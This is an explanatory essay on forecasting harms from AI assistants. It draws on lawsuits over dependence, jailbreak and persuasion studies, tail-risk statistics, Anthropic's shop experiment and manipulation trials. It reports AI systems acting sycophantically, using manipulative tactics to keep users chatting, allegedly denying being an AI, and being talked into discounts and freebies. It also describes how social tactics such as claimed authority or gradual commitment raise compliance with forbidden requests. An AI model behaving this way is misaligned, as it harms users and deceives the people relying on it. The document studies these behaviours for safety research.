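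On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, four months after Florida had done so. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states' main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. They also allege that the company used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users, increase their use of ChatGPT and make them dependent.

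These suits matter more for foresight than any single family's case. To decide whether OpenAI's claims of safety were unfounded, a court would have to look at what the company knew when it made them. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints rely partly on whistleblowers who say OpenAI should have been aware of the dangers. The system card complicates both sides' arguments because it shows that OpenAI knew of the risk of dependence and that it told the public.

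A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known what he planned. No test before launch could have predicted what one particular user would do, but a lab can foresee a kind of event without knowing whom it will involve. If a harm happens to one user in a million each year, a lab with a billion users should expect a thousand cases.

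Google faces a similar case over its assistant Gemini. The family of Jonathan Gavalas alleges that Gemini kept up a fictional relationship with him for months, denied being an AI when he asked, and led him to believe that he had to die. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. The company's own researchers had foreseen this kind of harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, published in April 2024 by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind, discussed how users might become emotionally dependent on assistants that seem human.

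Once lawyers or journalists have described a case in detail, anyone can build a test from it. Telos' *Oh baby* reports a test modelled on the Gavalas allegations. A scripted user in a romantic role play begins to doubt what is real, mentions a therapist's concern and finally demands to know what the assistant is. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 0.928 over six runs, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 0.642. Their overall scores on Telos' standard questions were almost the same, at 0.942 and 0.930. Telos, a small research lab, devised both the scenario and the scoring, and six runs is a small sample. Still, the difference is large enough for a developer to see which model needs more work before it goes into a companion app.

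### The withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users complained about disrupted work, while others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He wrote that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

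Of all the failures described here, this was the easiest to foresee. Replika's users had reacted the same way to a similar event in 2023. Jaime Banks had also published a study of people who lost their AI companions when another app, Soulmate, closed that September. OpenAI had warned of attachment in the system card, and Altman wrote a few days after the protest that the company had been tracking the subject closely for about a year. OpenAI therefore had enough information to predict the kind of harm, its direction and the group most likely to suffer.

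OpenAI may have overlooked how many people even a small minority of its users represents. GPT-5 scored better on most tests, and a lab looking at those scores can easily forget that some users value something the tests don't measure. In January 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final removal about two weeks ahead and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. With 800 million weekly users, that would be up to 800,000 people. Some of them protested again, although this time OpenAI had given notice and published a usage figure.

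### Why incident records give no rates

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, most of them news articles. Its editors check the submissions and group those that describe the same event. AIAAIC, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, relies on volunteers and covers controversies as well as incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically scans news from around the world, picks out articles about AI harms and combines those about the same event. The Human Line Project, a support group, gathers accounts directly from people who say that chatbots harmed them or a relative.

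The first three depend mostly on the press, so they tend to share its omissions. If all three list the same death, they may be relying on a single newspaper report. The press covers deaths and shootings but not a person who slowly stops calling friends, which is the harm OpenAI described in the system card and may be far more common. Lawsuits leave out still more cases, because a family has to find the conversations, suspect a connection and persuade a lawyer to take the case.

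The records also omit the number of people or conversations among which the incidents occurred, so a rise in reports may reflect a worse model, more users or more attentive journalists. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's billion weekly users died at that rate, about 90,000 would die by suicide each year even if the assistant had no effect on anyone. Many would have used it shortly before their deaths, and some would have told it about their distress. A few dozen lawsuits therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the overall risk, or rule out a serious effect. An increase of only 1% would mean 900 more deaths a year, and nobody could detect that from news reports.

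Causation is also contested in individual cases. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, so the worst conversations will often involve those who were most at risk anyway. A transcript can show that a model's replies were bad, but it is harder to establish whether better replies would have changed the outcome. Courts will have to decide that with far less information than a controlled experiment provides.

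Developers hold records that researchers could use to estimate how often teenagers had the kind of conversation that the families described. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the state attorneys general opposing the sale of Character.AI's data say it includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The intimacy of these chats makes them useful for research, but it is also a good reason not to share them widely.

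### Do these forecasts look good only in hindsight?

A sceptic can object that researchers publish so many warnings about AI that someone will find one to fit any failure. Suppose they had published 100 warnings and 10 had come true. A person who started from the 10 failures would find an earlier warning for each and conclude that experts can reliably predict failures, but a lab that had acted on all 100 warnings would have been wrong about 90 of them.

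Some well-known warnings did not come true, at least for years. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model that November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The system card gives a fairer sample than a search that starts from the failures, because OpenAI wrote down all its concerns at once. It lists six main risks of the voice mode, including imitating a user's voice, identifying speakers and reproducing copyrighted material. None of the six has led to anything like the litigation over dependence, but OpenAI had taken measures against all of them. For example, it built a detector for voice imitation that, in internal tests, caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices. For emotional reliance, it proposed only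 further study. When a harm that OpenAI took measures against does not appear, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the warning was wrong or the measures worked.

The objection holds for vague forecasts. OpenAI wrote that relationships with the model might help lonely people and might harm healthy relationships, which would fit almost any outcome. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming the subject but little for predicting events. The objection is much weaker against Østergaard, who named a vulnerable group and a mechanism before there were cases to explain. It hardly applies to the withdrawal of GPT-4o, when OpenAI repeated another company's mistake after publishing its own warning about attachment.

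How much false alarms matter also depends on what a lab does with a warning. If only 10 of 100 warnings came true, delaying a launch for each one would be absurd. But a small team might write tests for all 100 in a few months, which would be worth the effort even at that success rate. To write a test, a lab only needs to know what kind of failure to expect, and in most of these cases someone had predicted that.

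The table grades what someone had put in writing before each failure. "Partly" means a reader would have had to infer the forecast from work on a related question.

| Case | Best earlier warning | Kind | Direction | Rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostile replies, 2023 | Complaint from the trial in India | Yes | No | No | No |
| Replika users' distress, 2023 | Laestadius and colleagues on dependence | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
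| Character.AI, harm to minors (alleged) | LaMDA paper | Yes | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT, dependence and delusions (alleged) | GPT-4o system card, Østergaard | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Protest over GPT-4o's removal, 2025 | Replika users' reaction in 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini, Gavalas case (alleged) | Google DeepMind's 2024 paper | Yes | No | No | No |

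## Can red teaming forecast how users will talk an assistant out of its rules?

Some red teamers write hostile prompts by hand, some hold long conversations with the model, and some direct another model to attack it. To forecast how users will jailbreak an assistant by social means, such as claiming a profession or staying friendly for an hour, a lab needs testers who behave like future users and a rough estimate of how many of those users will try.

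### Why social tactics work on a model

Nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on language models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, think the most plausible explanation is how developers train them. The human writing that models learn from is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and treat members of their own group more leniently than strangers, and models pick up these patterns. Training on human feedback then reinforces the patterns, because the people who rate replies tend to prefer polite and cooperative ones.

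A model tends towards consistency because it writes each reply as a likely continuation of the conversation so far. In human dialogue, a speaker who has just agreed to several things usually agrees to the next. So after several cooperative replies, the model is more likely to cooperate again, even with a request it would have refused at the start.

Claimed roles work because the model usually has only the user's words to judge them by. A nurse asking about a dangerous dose and someone pretending to be a nurse can send exactly the same message. A developer could train the model to ignore all such claims, but then it would fail honest nurses. Any assistant that gives professionals more help than it gives the public will sometimes give that help to impostors.

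Microsoft's red team found that the larger models in the company's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that this makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

### Does one persuasion experiment predict the next?

The psychologist Robert Cialdini described seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested all seven on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each principle, they wrote a request that used it and a matched version that did not. Each request was for something the model should refuse, either an insult aimed at the user or instructions for making a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33.3% of the time without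 persuasion and 72.0% of the time with it.

In 2026, the group repeated this test in 126,000 conversations with three newer models, all of which reason before they answer. This time every request was for help making one of six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version of the request. Another language model sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and full help, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people.

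The table shows compliance rates for each principle. The 2025 figures are for the insult, and the 2026 figures combine all three models and six substances.

| Principle | 2025, without and with | 2026, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model has already agreed to something smaller) | 19%, 100% | 47%, 83% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 13%, 85% | 54%, 63% |
| Unity (the user claims a shared identity) | 2%, 47% | 23%, 45% |
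| Authority (an expert is involved) | 32%, 72% | 25%, 35% |
| Liking (the user pays a compliment) | 28%, 50% | 19%, 26% |
| Reciprocity (the user has done a favour) | 12%, 23% | 24%, 31% |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 90%, 96% | 57%, 76% |

A lab that had used the 2025 results to forecast those of 2026 would have been right about the kinds of failure, because all seven principles raised compliance again. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The lab would also have been right that commitment would have the largest effect.

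It would have been badly wrong about the sizes of the effects. The effect of scarcity fell from 72 percentage points to 9. Social proof went from the smallest effect to the third largest. Its effect on GPT-4o mini was small partly because the model complied so often without it that there was little room for an increase. Meincke and colleagues warn that the effects depend heavily on how researchers word each principle, so neither study gives a general ranking of them.

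The overall effect was also smaller in 2026, at 16 points compared with roughly 40 in the earlier study. Some of this drop is probably real progress, since the newer models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was flattering them. But the earlier study used an easier request, because an insult does no harm to a user who asks for one, so the drop does not measure how much the models improved.

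The 2026 rates are even less informative about ordinary use. The researchers used a pilot to choose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This is good experimental practice, because persuasion can't raise a rate that is already 100%, but it makes the 35.3% baseline depend on the choice of substances. If the researchers had chosen more dangerous ones, the baseline might have been close to zero, and the effect of persuasion might have been different too.

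### Customers against a shopkeeper

In an experiment, researchers choose the tactics, but Anthropic's staff chose their own when the company put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model, called Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety company that had already tested models on a simulated vending business, helped run the project.

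Employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. But customers talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A red team that had looked only for dangerous answers would have given this model a good report and missed how easily customers could talk it into losing money.

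Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and expected better instructions and tools to fix many of its failures. The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), tested that forecast using newer Claude models with better instructions, a customer-tracking system, and constant access to the price the shop had paid for each item. A second AI agent acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions.

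The number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, and the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. However, the chief executive gave three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price. It rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributed this partly to both agents running on the same underlying model and so sharing its weaknesses. If Anthropic had measured only discounts, the original problem, it would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

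Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, and some tried other things, such as buying gold bars below the market price. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business, and the organisers had to step in. The first phase had predicted Claudius's underlying weakness, an excessive willingness to please, but not the forms it would take.

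Anthropic noticed after some months that its staff were testing the shop less, perhaps because the novelty had worn off. It then gave a shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found new ways to get things for free. When a lab relies on its own staff for testing, reported failures can fall because the staff have lost interest, and the lab can easily mistake this for progress.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the operators used Claude to help them break into computer systems. They got Claude's help by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests.

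### From fixed lists to attackers that adapt

The simplest automated test for jailbreaks uses a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models. A lab sends each prompt to the new model and counts the refusals. The test is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and it is a good way to check that an update has not removed an old protection. But it doesn't cover what users try after the model refuses.

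In 2024, researchers at Scale AI asked human testers to hold multi-turn conversations with models whose defences had kept the success rate of automated single-turn attacks below 10%. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests. The low rates were accurate for the automated attacks but were a very poor forecast of what a patient person could do.

Two years later, OpenAI replaced its own benchmark, which was based on StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the replacement as a harder evaluation developed from red-teaming exercises, in which the attacker can probe the model, adapt to its answers and escalate over the course of a conversation. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1 on the new test, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better again. These results help forecast whether a new model will be harder to manipulate than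 the last, and they are more credible than results from a fixed list because each model faced an opponent that adjusted to it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports both kinds of test. For the fixed list, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then gave those prompts to GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors. GPT-6 Astra refused at high rates, and its predecessors did worse. OpenAI acknowledges that this difference is expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat the older models.

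The bias can be large. Two equally robust models might each fail on a different, random 5% of all possible prompts. If a lab makes its list entirely from the first model's failures, that model will refuse none of the listed prompts, while the second will refuse about 95%. OpenAI had half of its prompts written by an attacker it had not used to produce training data. That helps to show whether Astra learned something general or only how to resist one attacker, but it does not remove the bias against the older models.

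The second test is more convincing because its attackers adapt over several turns. OpenAI kept them out of Astra's training and describes them as quite different from the attackers used in training. The scoring is also strict, since a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra again did better than earlier models, so the ranking does not depend on the fixed list alone.

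OpenAI ran both tests on the model without the classifiers that screen conversations in its products, so the results exaggerate what users can achieve in practice. But testing the model by itself can also miss problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the software around a model has weaknesses of its own, and that the most effective attacks often combine several weaknesses.

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, or better, and that multi-turn strategies were highly effective against a wide range of models. The team recommends that testers start with simple methods, because real attackers are more likely to use them. This is also sound advice for forecasting, since a sophisticated attack may reveal an interesting flaw but does little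 to help predict what will happen after launch if hardly any user could carry it out.

Some users reach harmful content without trying to get past any rule. Microsoft's red teamers tested whether a chatbot's replies might make a distressed person's state worse. Over many turns, they played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, someone looking for mental health advice and someone who spoke of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user comes across it by accident than when someone extracts it deliberately, yet most safety research assumes a hostile user.

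These tests are harder to score than ordinary jailbreaks, where a tester can judge whether a recipe for a poison is usable, because the same comforting reply may be good for one grieving person and bad for another. Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and grade the possible harm to the user. Microsoft's team uses language models to score simple matters like hate speech, but considers them less reliable in specialised fields like medicine. OpenAI now runs similar conversations automatically with simulated users. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that even when a tester finds a harmful reply, the team may not know how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce such a reply again.

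### Small chances and many attempts

That likelihood matters because users can try more than once. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
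|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Making a model ten times more resistant to jailbreaks gives a determined attacker about ten times as much work but does not stop them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would defeat Sol 99.5% of the time and Astra 59% of the time, and thirty attempts would defeat Astra 93% of the time. But more attempts also give OpenAI's other defences, such as system-level classifiers and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, more chances to detect the attacker.

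The assumption that attempts are independent may be wrong. Suppose a lab sends 1,000 different attack prompts once each, and ten succeed. Every prompt might work 1% of the time, or ten prompts might always work and the rest never. A user who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance of success in the first case but only a 1% chance in the second. The lab can fix the second case by blocking the ten prompts, but in the first it has to make the whole model more robust. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so the lab also needs to know how the risk is distributed among the prompts.

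### Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, predict failures that a small test would miss. They begin with a prompt's "elicitation probability", the probability that it will produce the harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks harmless if a tester sends it once, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%.

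The researchers then look at the riskiest prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000), for example, is roughly what a lab should expect from the worst prompt in a set of 1,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, gives reasons to expect a regular pattern in these values. In simplified form:

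−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor.

Risk can grow quickly as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred works once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest in a thousand works once in 10,000. The probability has risen from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which halves the exponent. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will work once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in ten. A lab that tried a thousand test prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no failures.

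To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small sample of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the results on a much larger sample. In most of the experiments, they calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than generating full answers.

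Forecasts of the risk among 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the settings for the worst prompt, including some with only 100 test prompts, that share fell to 72%. The average error across those settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

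The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate may lead a lab to release a model it should have held back. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard bell curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

In a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated up to 500 actual answers per prompt and checked whether each contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts of the worst prompt's success rate were off by 17 percentage points on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time.

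A lab could use forecasts of this quality to decide whether to expect any failures at all, but they are less useful for planning. A tenfold error is the difference between one failure a month and one every three days, and a team that has to respond to each failure would need very different staffing for those two rates.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics to StrongREJECT, with 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 prompts to a test set and treated the rest as the deployment set. Their estimates from the test set closely matched the risk in the deployment set. However, because each request had 25 rewordings, the random split put versions of almost every request in both sets. The result shows that a lab can forecast how a model will respond to new wordings of familiar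 requests, but not whether it can forecast how the model will respond to new requests.

Jones and colleagues make a similar assumption by drawing the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same source. They also studied attackers who don't adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may. They suggest that a lab could take its test prompts from earlier use or a small beta trial, which would make them more like what people will write. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular assistant receives far more messages than that.

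### How many people will try, and with what?

Even if a lab has perfectly estimated p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for every tactic it knows, it still has to multiply p by the number of attempts to predict the number of successful jailbreaks. Red teaming does not measure the number of attempts. Take an assistant with a billion weekly users and a tactic that works once in 1,000 attempts. If one user in 100,000 tries it ten times a week, the lab should expect 100 successes a week. If one user in 1,000 does so, the lab should expect 10,000, even though the model is equally robust.

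A lab can estimate the number of attempts from its previous model's traffic, but that number can change overnight. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than computer-optimised ones. When a tactic becomes popular, many more people try it, and their attempts are more likely to succeed because somebody else has already refined it.

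Red teaming is better at comparing models than at counting failures. OpenAI's adaptive tests rank successive models under the same conditions, and a large difference between models probably carries over to real use if the tests include the tactics users prefer. Red teaming also identifies kinds of failure well, and the kinds that involve persuasion seem stable. The persuasion principles that worked on GPT-4o mini in 2025 still worked on larger models a year later, and the shop's customers exploited the same willingness to please in both phases. A lab can therefore be fairly confident that its next model will be vulnerable to false claims of authority and gradual requests, and it can test for both without knowing what story users will tell.

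A red-teaming forecast can leave open who will get around an assistant's rules and how, as the 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 shows. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, outside firms, and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours in total testing the model's safeguards before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cybersecurity help. Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was not currently possible, which amounts to a forecast that someone would find a narrower one.

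On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for every customer. They returned on 1 July. By Anthropic's account, the red team's finding had held up, since nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But the testers could not predict which narrow technique someone would find first, or that the government would consider it serious enough to stop the model's use.

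## What can studies with real people tell a lab in advance?

Red teaming tests what users can do to a model. To learn how the model affects them, a lab has to let people talk with it and compare them with people who used something else. It can do this before launch by paying participants and assigning them to groups at random, so that any large difference between the groups is probably due to the model. Such experiments last from a few minutes to a few weeks, so they may miss dependence that develops over months of daily use.

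### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to show how much they supported a policy, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented supplements they preferred.

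About a third of the participants then read cards that argued for one side. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five turns, without knowing that it had instructions to promote one option. Under "explicit steering", the instructions told it to use manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

Participants then rated their belief on the scale again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the person started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the right way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

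Moving a slider commits people to nothing, so the researchers also asked them to act. Participants could sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also put bonus money into a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. Participants learned at the end that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

The table shows odds ratios compared with the people who read cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high.

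| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46, 1.39 | 4.76, 3.53 | 1.04, 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10, 1.83 | 3.44, 3.05 | 1.42, 0.79 |
| Petition or request for advice | 1.34, 1.25 | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Bonus money committed | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.52, 1.38 | 1.16, 1.02 |

The effects on beliefs were largest in finance. Among people who had started with the opposite view, 65% switched after talking with the explicitly steered model, compared with 35% of those who read cards. In health, the figures were 55% and 46%. Actions changed less than beliefs. The share of people who invested their bonus rose from 52% to 62%, but the effects on donations, requests for financial advice and both health actions were small enough to be due to chance.

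A lab would have expected little danger if it had tested only health, but a lot if it had tested only finance. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. Part of the gap may come from the cards used for comparison in the health study, which took the form of reviews by other people and were more convincing than the cards in the other studies, leaving the model less room to do better. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it less engaging on the subject.

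The paper compares how often each outcome occurred in each country, but gives no odds ratios for individual countries. Of the 24 comparisons between India and a Western country, 22 showed a significant difference, compared with 5 of the 12 between the UK and the US. Indian participants in the health and policy studies were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. These figures include the people who only read cards, so they may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give money, as well as how easily an AI can sway them. Whatever the reason for the differences, a lab can't assume that a rate measured in Britain will hold in India.

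### Why counting tactics is a weak proxy

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so a lab would prefer to count manipulative tactics in a model's transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such counts predict how many people the model influences. They used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning an out-group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

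A prediction based only on these counts would have overestimated the difference in harm between the two versions. The first flipped the beliefs of about 49% of the people who had started on the other side, compared with 46% for the second, and none of the four outcomes in the policy studies differed significantly between them. Individual tactics did not reliably predict harm either. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned others or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have resorted to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

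An equal number of changed minds does not mean equal harm, because the researchers' measure of efficacy includes honest persuasion, and the less manipulative version may have moved people with facts. Explicit steering did make a clear difference in health, where it flipped 55% of beliefs, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the tactics caused this difference.

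The counts are also uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but on difficult ones it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Counting still makes sense for a lab that objects to manipulation whether or not it succeeds. But in the one subject where anyone has checked, the counts were a poor predictor of how many people would change their minds.

DeepMind also gave the model a hidden goal, which an ordinary assistant does not have. The experiments therefore measure what Gemini could do for someone who misused it. DeepMind uses them to check the model against an exploratory capability threshold. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

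### When a companion won't say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps responded with attempts to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37% of cases, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

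That audit measured propensity. To measure efficacy, the researchers had American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4, and analysed the results for 1,161 of them. Each participant sent a farewell and received one of six replies, five of them modelled on the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
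|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.60 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| It complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| It needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The most harmless-sounding reply had the largest effect, and the most desperate had the smallest. A lab that ranked the replies by how manipulative they look would have put these two in the wrong order, and counting Gemini's appeals to guilt would have misled it in a similar way.

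People stayed after the hint because they were curious. Some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and wrote back to object, but none were explained by enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied, and in about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. A lab that A/B tested such a reply and measured time spent would therefore count it as a success even though it annoyed users.

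A lab could use these results to estimate the total effect on an app's users. The five replies added 44 seconds on average. If users say goodbye in a fifth of their conversations and the app tries to keep them from leaving 59% of those times, it would gain about five seconds per conversation. That is very little unless repetition makes staying longer a habit, which a single 15-minute chat cannot test.

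### Four weeks of conversation

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

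The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. People assigned to use voice were somewhat less lonely and dependent than those assigned to type, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but tended to be less dependent. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial could not show how they would have fared without one.

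The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked more even if the chatbot had no effect on them. A lab could use this correlation to decide which users to monitor, but not to predict that shorter sessions would help.

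*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study conducted with OpenAI that also lasted 28 days, in which participants talked about personal issues for five minutes a day. Their preference for seeking support from other people fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI support rose by 11.6%. The paper argues that people come to rely on AI for emotional support by accident, after a good experience while using it for something else. If so, a lab that tests only its companion products will miss part of the effect.

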